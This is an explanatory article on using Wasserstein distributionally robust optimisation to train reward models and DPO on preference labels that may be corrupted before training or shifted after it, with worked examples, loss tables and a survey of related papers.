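# Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation as a defence against corrupted or unrepresentative training labels

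## Unreliable labels and training against a worst case

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation (Wasserstein DRO) is a method of training statistical models when the available data may misrepresent the conditions in which the model will be used. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss on the observed examples. Wasserstein DRO instead minimises the expected loss under the worst data distribution within a set distance of the observed one. The distance measures how much individual examples must change to turn one distribution into the other. The method was developed in operations research, and since 2025 researchers have also tried it on language models that learn from people's judgements.

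A label is the recorded judgement attached to an example, such as the class of an image or which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. According to AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, training on human preferences is the main way most AI developers try to make their language models safe, even though people cannot reliably judge AI behaviour in every situation. A method built to withstand bad data could help anyone who trains on such labels and suspects that many are unreliable, but how much it helps depends on what is wrong with them.

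### How labels go wrong

The simplest fault in a label is a careless mistake by the annotator. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three members of their own laboratory re-judge 160 pairs of answers from Anthropic-HH, a popular public dataset of human preferences. In one pair, a user had agreed that board games were a great idea for a date and wanted other suggestions. The original annotator preferred an answer that kept talking about board games to one that proposed dancing, hiking and cooking together. By majority vote, the new judges contradicted the original label in 25% of cases. In another 25%, they found both answers bad. The original annotators could not record that verdict, so they had to pick an answer more or less arbitrarily. The rate of contradicted labels is not a precise error rate, because the three judges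 agreed only moderately with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, which is not very far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but as you would expect, labels were less stable when the initial preference was weaker.

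*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical counterpart to both observations, using two models of label noise. In one, every label has the same chance of being wrong, and the flip rate is the share of labels that are wrong. In the other, a wrong label becomes more likely as the two answers get closer in true quality. Random errors like these do fairly little harm. Under idealised assumptions, with examples in two well-separated clusters, Im and Li prove that a model can keep its error near zero even when the flip rate is close to one half, and the rate can get closer to one half as the dataset grows. When the clusters overlap, this takes much more data.

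Collecting more data does not remove a systematic error. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers of varying assertiveness, and found that assertiveness skewed annotators' judgements of how many factual errors an answer contained. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists similar problems: longer answers seem more helpful, annotators prefer fluent wrong answers, and their standards drift over time.

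Annotators' inconsistency can skew labels in one direction, even though it looks like random noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the harmfulness scores, from 0 to 100, that the same annotator gave to near-identical prompts. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to much the same request in different words. The more inconsistent half of the annotators rated prompts as less harmful than the other half did, by 13.2 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtered verdicts would produce a better model.

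Annotators can disagree without any of them making an error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual votes behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Even after setting aside the pairs on which everyone had only a slight preference or none, annotators favoured opposite answers on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Over 75% of these disagreements were about matters such as how long or technical an answer should be, or arose from a prompt that allowed more than one reading, so more careful labelling would not remove them.

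Labels may also be unreliable because they come from the wrong people or from a model. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, with some answers drawing on personal details and others not. A language model given the same personal details matched the users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and ready-made scoring models matched them 58.8% of the time on average. Both picked the personalised answer substantially more often than the users did. A dataset labelled by such a judge could be consistent and still misrepresent the users' preferences.

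Corruption before training means errors in the data the model learns from. Shift after training means that those data, even if recorded correctly, differ from the data the model is later used on. There is much more reason to expect Wasserstein DRO to help with shift than with corruption.

### Preference pairs, reward models and the margin

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, two answers, and a label saying which answer someone preferred. Write $y_w$ for the answer labelled better and $y_l$ for the other one. To learn from such pairs, a training method needs some link between the quality of two answers and the choice a person makes between them. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference in scores:

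$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance of either choice. A lead of 2 points gives the better answer an 88% chance.

A reward model is a model, usually a large neural network, that learns to supply these scores. Training adjusts it until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the negative logarithm of their probability. The formula gets shorter with one more definition. The margin $m$ is the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the other, so it is positive when model and label agree. The loss on one pair is then

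$$\ell = -\log\sigma(m) = \log\big(1+e^{-m}\big), \qquad m = r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l).$$

The logistic loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 0.13 at a margin of 2. If the label on a pair with a margin of 2 is reversed by mistake, the margin becomes −2 and the loss rises to 2.13. A single wrong label on a pair about which the model is rightly confident can therefore affect training more than many correct labels.

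In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. The score of an answer becomes a measure of how much likelier the trained model $\pi_\theta$ makes that answer than a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, usually the model from which training started. The margin is

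$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the scale. The loss is again $\log(1+e^{-m})$. As Im and Li point out, some rival methods keep this margin and only exchange the logistic function for another one, such as a squared loss. So most of what can be said about bad labels in reward models carries over to DPO, with a different recipe for the score.

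The formula also shows what is lost when several votes become one label. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that standard DPO treats a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. If all five votes of a 3–2 split go into the data as separate labels, the loss on that pair is lowest where $\sigma(m)=3/5$, a margin of only about 0.41. If only the majority verdict goes in, increasing the margin always lowers the loss, however large the margin already is. Keeping the separate votes does not fully solve the problem, though, because reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on every individual vote still separated the two answers in divisive pairs about as decisively as in uncontroversial ones.

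### How far apart are two datasets?

Wasserstein DRO requires a measure of how close two distributions of data are. The distributions are usually pictured as two piles of dirt. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the Wasserstein distance as the least effort needed to turn one pile into the other, given the effort of moving a unit of dirt between any two places.

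In the case of data, the "places" are possible examples and the dirt is probability. Let the distribution $P$ put weight $p_i$ on example $\xi_i$, and let $Q$ put weight $q_j$ on example $\zeta_j$. The transport cost $c(\xi_i,\zeta_j)$ is the price of changing the one example into the other, which includes the price of flipping its label. A transport plan is a table of non-negative numbers $\gamma_{ij}$ stating how much weight moves from $\xi_i$ to $\zeta_j$. Its rows must add up to the weights in $P$ and its columns to the weights in $Q$, so that nothing disappears on the way. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

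$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j} c(\xi_i,\zeta_j)\,\gamma_{ij}.$$

For continuous distributions, integrals replace the sums. Other versions raise distances to a power $p$ and take the $p$-th root at the end; the one above corresponds to $p=1$.

A tiny example helps. Take a single pair of answers, A and B, which a large group of people compare. In distribution $P$, 80% of the labels favour A and 20% favour B. In distribution $Q$ the split is 70/30. Let a flip of a label cost 1 and let leaving it alone cost nothing. The cheapest plan looks like this:

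| | Ends as "A is better" | Ends as "B is better" | Weight in $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts as "A is better" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Starts as "B is better" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weight in $Q$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

Only the 0.1 in the top row changes its label, so the total cost is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. No plan can cost less, because every plan must move a tenth of the total weight off "A is better", so the distance between the two distributions is 0.1. Many plans cost more. Reassigning all the labels at random in the proportions 70/30, for example, would flip 0.24 in one direction and 0.14 in the other, at a cost of 0.38. If a flip cost 5 instead of 1, the distance would be 0.5.

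A Wasserstein ball is the set of all distributions within a given distance, called the radius, of a chosen distribution, called the centre. In most applications, the centre is the observed data with equal weight on each example. If changing one example's label counts as a distance of 1, a radius of 0.1 allows up to a tenth of the labels to change. Around the 80/20 split, the ball therefore contains every split from 70/30 to 90/10.

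A Wasserstein ball can allow changes to the prompt or the answers as well as the label. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) defines the distance between two examples as the distance between their features, plus a fixed penalty $\kappa$ if their labels differ. The method's behaviour depends heavily on the choice of $\kappa$.

### The training objective

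Even when every label is correct, choosing the model with the lowest loss on a training sample tends to select one that fits chance features of that sample. Its loss on new data will therefore be higher, on average, than its training loss. Kuhn and colleagues call this the optimizer's curse, and wrong or unrepresentative labels make it worse.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) responds by changing the question. It replaces the average loss on the observed data with the worst expected loss over a whole set of distributions, and looks for the model that makes this worst case as small as possible. When the set is a Wasserstein ball, the objective reads

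$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P_N)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(\xi)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\hat P_N$ for the observed data of $N$ examples, $\rho$ for the radius and $\ell_\theta$ for the loss. The objective can be read as a game in which the trainer picks a model and an imaginary opponent, who knows the model, then rearranges the data to raise its loss as much as $\rho$ allows. For a fixed model, the value of the inner maximum is the robust loss. At radius zero the opponent cannot change the data, so the objective reduces to ordinary training. The inner maximum is hard to compute directly because it ranges over infinitely many distributions, but a duality theorem turns it into a much more manageable problem.

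The method's appeal is a guarantee that follows directly from its definition. If the distribution the model will meet lies in the ball, the model's expected loss on it cannot exceed the robust loss. A ball that is too small may not contain that distribution, in which case the guarantee does not apply, and one that is too large protects against data the model will never meet.

The A and B example shows what the opponent does. Ordinary training on the 80/20 split settles on a model that gives A an 80% chance. Against a model that favours A, the most damaging distribution in a ball of radius 0.1 is the 70/30 split, since it contains the most labels that the model finds surprising. The robust solution is a model that gives A a 70% chance. Here are the average logistic losses of both models:

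| Model | Data split 80/20 | Data split 70/30 | Data split 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (80% for A) | 0.500 | 0.639 | 0.362 |
| Wasserstein DRO (70% for A) | 0.526 | 0.611 | 0.441 |

The robust model does slightly worse than the ordinary one on the observed data, and slightly better if the users turn out to be more divided than the annotators. The last column covers the case where people really favour A by 90 to 10 and careless annotators blurred this to 80/20. The robust model then does clearly worse than the ordinary one, because it guards against more dissent than the labels show when there is actually less.

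### From stock-keeping to language models

Planning for the worst distribution is older than modern machine learning. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed robust optimisation, which uses no probabilities and prepares for the worst single outcome in a set. It attracted little attention until the late 1990s. The method is too cautious because it treats a barely conceivable outcome as seriously as a likely one.

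DRO sits between the two approaches because it uses probabilities but allows for uncertainty about them. For a long time its practitioners followed Scarf and considered all distributions with a certain mean and variance. That set includes some very odd distributions, since very different ones can share the same mean and variance. The alternative was to consider only distributions within a ball around the observed data. The first popular balls used density-ratio measures such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compare how much probability two distributions give to the same point.

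*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) uses a photograph to illustrate the problem with these divergence balls. The observer has a low-contrast copy of the true picture, and a third version is so dark that hardly any detail remains. By KL divergence, the true picture is further from the copy (5.05) than the dark version is (2.33), so any KL ball around the copy that includes the true picture must also include the dark one. By Wasserstein distance, the true picture is closer (30.7, against 84.0 for the dark version), because the measure treats a slightly lighter grey as close to the original grey. Gao and Kleywegt also note that a KL ball contains only distributions over points already present in its centre. If each preference pair appears once, with one label, a KL ball can therefore only give the pair more or less weight, whereas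 a Wasserstein ball can flip its label.

The theory of optimal transport, which studies the most efficient way to move mass, goes back to Gaspard Monge in 1781 and Leonid Kantorovich in the 1940s. Its use for DRO developed around 2015, when Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn, and separately Chaoyue Zhao and Yongpei Guan, showed that the min-max problem can often be solved in practice. In the same year, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues applied this approach to logistic regression, allowing for unreliable labels from the start. Gao and Kleywegt then extended the theory to a much wider range of data and distances.

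The method reached preference training about a decade later. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (February 2025) combines DPO with a Wasserstein ball, using Gao and Kleywegt's duality theorem. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (March 2025) instead uses a ball based on total variation and targets changes in the prompts that users send. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this line of work as a hedge against shifted preference data, and also includes a 2025 extension of REBEL, another preference-training algorithm. *TPO* (October 2026) uses a ball that ranges over label flips within each group in the data, and separately perturbs the numerical representation of the prompt.

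## Were the labels wrong before training, or will preferences differ after it?

In the example of answers A and B, Wasserstein DRO did better than ordinary training when users were more divided than the annotators, but worse when careless annotators had made people look more divided than they are. Anyone considering the method should work out which of these situations they face before choosing a distance and radius.

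### Who moves first

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, separate three things that can go wrong between collecting data and using a model:

| Problem | Where the recorded data come from | Where the model is used |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | The true distribution, but with too few examples | The true distribution |
| Shift after training | The true distribution | A different distribution |
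| Corruption before training | A corrupted version of the true distribution | The true distribution |

Corruption happens before the trainer chooses a model, while overfitting and distribution shift cause harm afterwards. Blanchet and colleagues describe each situation as a game against an opponent, in which the trainer's best strategy depends on who moves first.

When conditions may shift after training, the trainer must choose a model before the opponent chooses a distribution, and cannot revise it afterwards. It therefore makes sense to prepare for the worst distribution in the ball by minimising the DRO objective.

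When labels are corrupt, the opponent moves first and has to spoil the data without knowing what the trainer will do with them. The trainer then sees the spoiled data, which still hold a good deal of information about the truth, and can try to repair them. Write $\mathcal{R}$ for the set of clean distributions that might lie behind the recorded one. Blanchet and colleagues suggest choosing the model and the repair together:

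$$\min_\theta \min_{Q\in\mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}[\ell_\theta(\xi)].$$

This is an optimistic choice of distribution, whereas DRO makes a pessimistic one. A wrong label usually contradicts a pattern that the correct labels support, so the model has a high loss on it. Removing or correcting the label lowers the average loss, so a search for nearby data with a low loss tends to undo errors. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) relies on the same heuristic and contrasts it with DRO, which looks for changes that raise the loss. The optimistic search can also use a Wasserstein ball. In the version that *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation* (Chen, Chern and colleagues, 2024) describes, the trainer may delete a suspect example, correct its label or replace it with another example.

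Suppose five people rate an answer 6, 7, 7, 8 and, by a typo, 70. The typo raises the average to 19.6, far above the other four ratings. Blanchet and colleagues cite a result by Jiang and Xie about a trainer who can reweight the ratings, within a certain limit, to minimise the squared error. The trainer's estimate is the median, here 7, because ratings far from the estimate get very little weight. An opponent who could reweight the ratings within the same limit would put extra weight on the 70.

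Most label faults are either corruption, where the labels were wrong before training, or shift, where preferences differ after it. A careless click is corruption. If the annotators' tastes differ from the users', or a language model judges in the users' place, the labels may accurately record the wrong preferences, and the problem is shift. Honest disagreement among annotators is a fault only if the users split in different proportions. Systematic bias is harder to classify, as a small calculation will show.

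### The argument that a ball also covers wrong labels

Not everyone reserves DRO for shift. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, had medical data in mind, where equipment faults and data-entry errors are common, and they present Wasserstein DRO as a defence against corrupted training data. Their argument has four steps:

1. The recorded data are a mixture. A share $1-q$ comes from the clean distribution $P$ and a share $q$ from an outlying distribution $P_{\text{out}}$.
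2. The distances from the mixture to $P_{\text{out}}$ and to $P$ stand in the ratio $(1-q)/q$. If less than half the data are bad, the clean distribution is therefore the closer one.
3. With enough data, a suitable radius gives a ball around the recorded data that includes the clean distribution and excludes the outlying one.
4. A model trained against this ball is therefore robust to the outliers.

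Step 2 is a theorem, and the reason for it is simple. To turn the clean distribution into the mixture, only a share $q$ of the probability has to move. To turn the outlying distribution into the mixture, a share $1-q$ has to move. Hence

$$W(P,P_{\text{mix}})=q\,W(P,P_{\text{out}}),\qquad W(P_{\text{out}},P_{\text{mix}})=(1-q)\,W(P,P_{\text{out}}).$$

Chen and Paschalidis illustrate this with clean data spread evenly over ten points from 0.1 to 1, and outliers that fall on 1 or 2 with equal probability. The two distributions are 0.95 apart. With 20% outliers, according to the formulas, the clean distribution is 0.19 from the mixture and the outlying one is 0.76 from it, so a radius anywhere between those values would include the first and exclude the second. Such a radius is hard to find in practice because, as they note, neither distribution is known.

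The same reasoning applies to preference labels, as an example with hypothetical numbers shows. Suppose people truly prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and annotators accidentally flip 20% of the labels. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. If only labels can change and each flip counts as a distance of 1, the clean distribution is 0.16 away from the recorded one. The outlying distribution, in which every clean label is reversed and A wins only 10% of the time, is 0.64 away. A radius of 0.2 lies between these distances, as step 3 requires. The ball then covers preference rates from 0.54 to 0.94, which includes the true rate of 0.9 and leaves 0.1 well outside.

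Steps 1 to 3 therefore hold, but step 4 is weak. The ball also contains a rate of 0.54, which annotators would have produced by flipping 45% of the labels. A similar problem arises whatever the numbers. A mixture with a larger share $q'$ of bad data lies at a distance of $(q'-q)\,W(P,P_{\text{out}})$ from the recorded data, so any radius large enough to include the truth, at a distance of $q\,W(P,P_{\text{out}})$, also includes a dataset with twice the actual share of bad data. Excluding the distribution made up entirely of outliers does not prevent this. As in the 80/20 example, Wasserstein DRO optimises for the worst rate in the ball, which is now 0.54.

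### What does it help to have the truth in the ball?

If the Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution, a model's true loss cannot exceed its robust loss. This is the method's basic guarantee, and Kuhn and colleagues state that it is at least as likely to hold as the ball is to contain the true distribution. The bound holds for all models at once, so it holds for the one Wasserstein DRO selects, and no other model has a lower bound.

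A model with a lower guaranteed maximum loss can still have a higher loss at the true rate. In the example, ordinary training matches the recorded rate and gives A a 74% chance. Wasserstein DRO gives A a 54% chance, which minimises expected loss at the worst rate in the ball. The robust model's expected loss is guaranteed not to exceed 0.69, compared with 0.78 for the ordinary model. At the true rate of 0.9, however, the robust model's expected loss is about 0.63 and the ordinary model's is about 0.41.

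Kuhn and colleagues distinguish two measures of performance. *Out-of-sample disappointment* is how much worse a model does in use than on its training data, and *excess risk* is how far it falls short of the best possible model. A ball that contains the true distribution protects against disappointment, but recovering people's real preferences from bad labels requires low excess risk. The best possible loss at a rate of 0.9 is about 0.33, so ordinary training has an excess risk of 0.08 and the robust model has one of 0.31.

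If the ball contains the true distribution, excess risk is also limited. The robust model's true loss is then no more than its worst-case loss over the ball, which is no more than the best model's worst-case loss because Wasserstein DRO minimises that quantity. But this limit is very loose when the ball is wide. In the example, it would allow the robust model's true loss to exceed the best model's by up to 0.79.

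More data can tighten this limit if the only problem is a small sample, because the ball can then shrink, but not if the labels are corrupt. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) point out in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* that statistical error fades as the sample grows, while the effect of corruption typically stays. With a million more labels from the same careless annotators, A would still win 74% of the time, and a ball around that rate would still need a radius of 0.16 to reach the true rate.

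*Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) classifies min-max DRO as one-sided robustness and contrasts it with a two-sided kind. One-sided robustness limits how high the loss can go, but it does not require the trained model to stay close to the one that clean data would have produced.

### The same ball under corruption and under shift

Now suppose that the recorded 74% was correct, and that the model's eventual users prefer A only 60% of the time. The table gives the expected logistic loss in this case, in the case of flipped labels, and in the case where nothing is wrong at all. It also includes an optimistic model, which uses the same ball but trains on the most favourable rate in it, 0.94. (One-sided preferences are the easiest to predict.)

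| Actual preference for A | Ordinary training (74% for A) | Wasserstein DRO (54% for A) | Optimistic training (94% for A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, because annotators flipped labels | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 0.74, as recorded | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 0.6, because the users differ | 0.72 | 0.68 | 1.16 |

Under shift, Wasserstein DRO does better than ordinary training by only 0.04, and the advantage appears only when users' preference for A falls below about 64%. Under corruption, it does worse than ordinary training by 0.23. Optimistic training comes close to the best possible loss when the labels are corrupt, but it is by far the worst choice when they are correct. Someone who mistakes one problem for the other would do better with ordinary training.

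Wasserstein DRO does badly in the top row because it corrects in the wrong direction. Random flips pull the recorded rate towards 50%, so the true rate is further from 50% than the recorded one, but the robust model moves even closer to 50%. A trainer who knows the flip rate can recover the true rate exactly, as (0.74 − 0.2)/(1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.9, and noise-corrected losses build on this idea. Wasserstein DRO can use the flip rate only to set the size of the ball.

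Swapping the two distributions shows that the order of events matters even when the distance is the same. Suppose annotators correctly record that 90% prefer A, but users later prefer A only 74% of the time. The two rates are 0.16 apart, as before. With a ball of radius 0.2 around 0.9, Wasserstein DRO gives A a 70% chance and has a loss of 0.58, while ordinary training stays at 90% and has a loss of 0.68. Chen and Paschalidis also discuss this reverse case, with clean training data and outliers at test time. Their argument is much stronger there, because the model will be tested on the mixture that the ball is meant to cover.

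Labels can also be systematically biased. Annotators who are too easily impressed by a confident tone might choose A 74% of the time when careful judges would choose it 60% of the time. Although this corruption happens before training, the losses are those in the bottom row of the table, and the robust model wins. It would lose if the bias had instead hidden some of A's real advantage. The result depends on whether the true preferences are harder or easier to predict than the training labels. Random flips always make the true preferences look harder to predict than they are, but a bias can have either effect. When nobody knows which effect it has, there is no obvious correction to make, and preparing for the worst is easier to defend.

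### Optimism needs assumptions too

Corrupt labels do not automatically call for the optimistic formula. Chan and colleagues object that the formula is the opposite of a robust one, and that its supporters justify it by showing that it reproduces established methods of robust statistics, not by deriving it from first principles. Like Blanchet and colleagues, they see a conflict between robust statistics, which tries to find and suppress suspicious examples, and DRO, which gives extra weight to examples with a high loss, but they explain the conflict differently.

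Chan and colleagues consider an adversary who can move a small share of the probability anywhere. They look for the smallest set of distributions that still contains the true one with the required confidence. If the true distribution could be anything, even this set includes distributions that put some weight on the most damaging example possible, because without assumptions about genuine data, nobody can distinguish an example the adversary planted from one that is real but rare. Assuming that the true distribution belongs to a known family, such as the normal distributions, rules out many of these distributions. For a class of such families, they prove that the remaining set is never wider than a confidence interval based on Peter Huber's classical estimator from 1964. They conclude that DRO is cautious because it assumes too little about the true distribution, not because it considers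 the worst case.

The best theoretical support for optimism also depends on an assumption of this kind. Blanchet and colleagues cite a theorem about estimating an average when an adversary has altered a small share of the data. The optimistic estimate's error scales as well as possible with that share, the sample size and the number of dimensions. But this requires the trainer to consider only repaired distributions that are "resilient", which roughly means that deleting a few examples hardly changes the average. Blanchet and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds when the corruption is small in Wasserstein distance.

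Preference labels show why some assumption is unavoidable. If 26% of the votes go to B, those votes may be mistakes or sincere preferences, and the records look the same either way. If they are sincere, optimistic training removes most of a real minority's votes, which is why the losses in the lower rows of the table are high. Having people judge a sample of the pairs again, more carefully, can help to distinguish the two cases. If the new judges agree with one another and contradict the old labels, the old labels were probably wrong. If they split in much the same proportions as before, the labels probably don't need correcting.

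### Noise and shift in preference training

Researchers in preference training often treat the two problems separately. *TPO* lists the Wasserstein and KL versions of DPO as methods that allow for uncertainty about the preference distribution, and lists rDPO and Dr. DPO under preference noise. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) also separates work on correcting wrong labels from work on distributionally robust training. Some methods try to protect against both problems.

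Others offer a single remedy for both problems. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents DPO-PRO, a method that puts a chi-squared ball around the recorded preference rate for each pair of answers. The paper recommends it against "distributional shifts or other forms of noise". It argues that people's true preferences cannot be obtained in practice, and that more data would probably not resolve the uncertainty. That is a fair reason for caution, but it does not show whether the true rate is above or below the recorded one.

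There is also experimental evidence that seems to contradict the calculation above. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) tests the DPO-PRO family on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 preference pairs. A reward model supplies the "true" preference rate $q^*$ for each pair, and training uses the corrupted rate

$$q_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,q^*+\alpha\,(1-q^*),$$

which is the formula that turned 0.9 into 0.74. Although the paper speaks of a shift between training and evaluation, this is corruption before training. The DPO-PRO methods nevertheless became more robust relative to the alternatives as the noise increased. The result is a warning against treating the distinction as a law, but it does not carry over directly to Wasserstein DRO. The ball is of a different kind, and the evaluation scores the answers that the trained model writes, not its loss on the true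 preferences. A model can predict preference rates poorly and still write good answers.

The 0.74 example also assumes that the model learns the recorded rate, as if many people had labelled the same pair, which could understate the benefit of a robust method. Most pairs have a single label, and a large model can memorise it. Suppose that everyone agrees about the better answer in each pair, that a fifth of the labels are wrong, and that the model assigns 99% probability to whichever answer was marked as better. Its average loss on the true preferences is then 0.93. Training against a label-only ball of radius 0.2 would hold the model's confidence at 80% and reduce the loss to 0.50. This improvement comes entirely from lower confidence, which a trainer could also get by stopping training earlier, and the model still ranks the wrong answer higher in every pair with a wrong label.

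## Setting up the ball: its centre, what may move and at what cost

Setting up a Wasserstein ball means choosing its centre, the parts of an example that may change, the cost of each change, and the radius. The radius comes last because it can't be interpreted without the costs. With a radius of 0.2, a fifth of the labels can flip if each flip costs 1, but only one in fifty can if each flip costs 10.

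### The centre

The centre is usually the raw data, but if several people judged the same pair, the trainer must decide how to enter their votes. If they split 3–2, entering each vote separately puts the centre for that pair at 60% for the favoured answer, while entering only the majority verdict puts it at 100%. With a flip cost of 1, a ball centred on the verdict needs a radius of 0.4 to reach the votes actually cast. It is better to enter the votes separately and use the radius only for doubts about them.

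When a pair has only one vote, or none, a model can supply the preference rate. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* lists several ways to get one. The trainer can query a language-model judge repeatedly and average its verdicts, ask it for a numerical score, or read off the probabilities it gives to the two verdicts. A ready-made reward model also works, since the Bradley–Terry formula turns its scores into a rate. But all these rates measure the model's confidence, which may have little to do with how far people agree. If a judge is consistently wrong, the ball's centre will be in the wrong place.

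The centre can also be a cleaned-up estimate, because the theory of Gao and Kleywegt allows any distribution there. This helps with random label flips, where a ball around the raw data moves the model in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, such flips turned a true rate of 90% into a recorded 74%. Suppose the trainer knows only that the flip rate is between 15% and 25%, with 20% as the best guess. The best estimate of the true rate is then 90%, but it could be anywhere from 84% to 98%. A label-only ball of radius 0.08 around 90% covers that range, and its robust solution gives A an 82% chance. The table compares the expected logistic losses.

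| Method | Loss if the true rate is 0.9 | Loss if the recorded 0.74 was right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the raw labels (74% for A) | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Ball of radius 0.2 around the raw labels (54% for A) | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Corrected labels, no ball (90% for A) | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Ball of radius 0.08 around the corrected labels (82% for A) | 0.35 | 0.59 |

Nearly all of the gain in the first column comes from the correction. The ball does little harm there and removes most of the damage in the second column, where no labels were flipped and the trainer should not have corrected any.

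### What may move

WDPO, the method in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, puts a single ball around the joint distribution of prompts, answers and labels. All three may change, and the ball's radius limits their combined change.

*TPO* splits the budget among three balls, one for the shares of different groups in the data, one for the prompts and one for the labels. Each ball has its own radius, so allowing larger shifts in the prompts does not allow more label flips. The answers cannot change, because the dataset fixes which two answers people compared. *TPO* enforces this by assigning an infinite transport cost to any change in them.

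*TPO* also gives each preference pair its own label ball. If 1,000 pairs with one label each share a budget that lets a tenth of the labels flip, the opponent can reverse 100 labels outright, and will pick the ones that hurt the model most. If each pair has its own budget instead, the opponent can shift only a tenth of the weight on each label. The shared ball contains every distribution that the separate balls allow, so its robust loss is at least as high. The shared ball suits errors that cluster on certain pairs, such as those that one careless annotator judged.

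*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* proposes DPO-PRO, which lets only the preference rate move. The paper's argument is that developers control where the prompts come from and generate the answers themselves, so more data reduces the uncertainty about both, but not about people's judgements. This is convincing if the training prompts resemble those in use. A ball over labels offers no protection if users ask about quite different things.

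### What a change should cost

The theory allows the trainer many choices of transport cost. Kuhn and colleagues require only that it is never negative, is zero when an example is left unchanged, and satisfies a mild continuity condition (lower semicontinuity). It can be infinite. Gao and Kleywegt add that many of their results still hold if a change in one direction has a higher cost than the reverse.

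A label flip therefore need not have the same cost for every example. If annotators tend to favour long answers, the trainer can set a low cost for flipping a label where the longer answer won and a high cost where the shorter answer won. Reversing a 5–0 vote can also have a higher cost than reversing a single person's choice. The trainer can use these costs to mark which labels look suspicious. *TPO* instead gives every flip a cost of 1.

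Allowing prompts to change requires a numerical measure of how different two texts are. *TPO* sets the transport cost to half the squared distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. This cost depends on how well the embeddings capture meaning, and two prompts with similar embeddings may still call for opposite answers.

Many papers define the cost as a distance $d$ raised to a power $p$, the order of the Wasserstein distance. A higher order lowers the cost of small changes relative to large ones. With $p=1$, moving every example by 0.1 costs 0.1, the same as moving a tenth of them by 1. With $p=2$, the first costs 0.01 and the second still costs 0.1. An order of 2 therefore suits small inaccuracies spread over all the data, and an order of 1 is more natural for a few large errors.

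The order $p$ must also be high enough for the loss. Gao and Kleywegt show that if the loss grows faster than $d^p$ as an example moves far away, the robust loss is infinite at any positive radius. Squared error on unbounded data therefore needs an order of at least 2. Logistic loss grows only linearly, so an order of 1 is enough. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains that this case is more delicate because the loss and the cost then grow at the same rate. The robust loss can be finite without any distribution in the ball reaching it.

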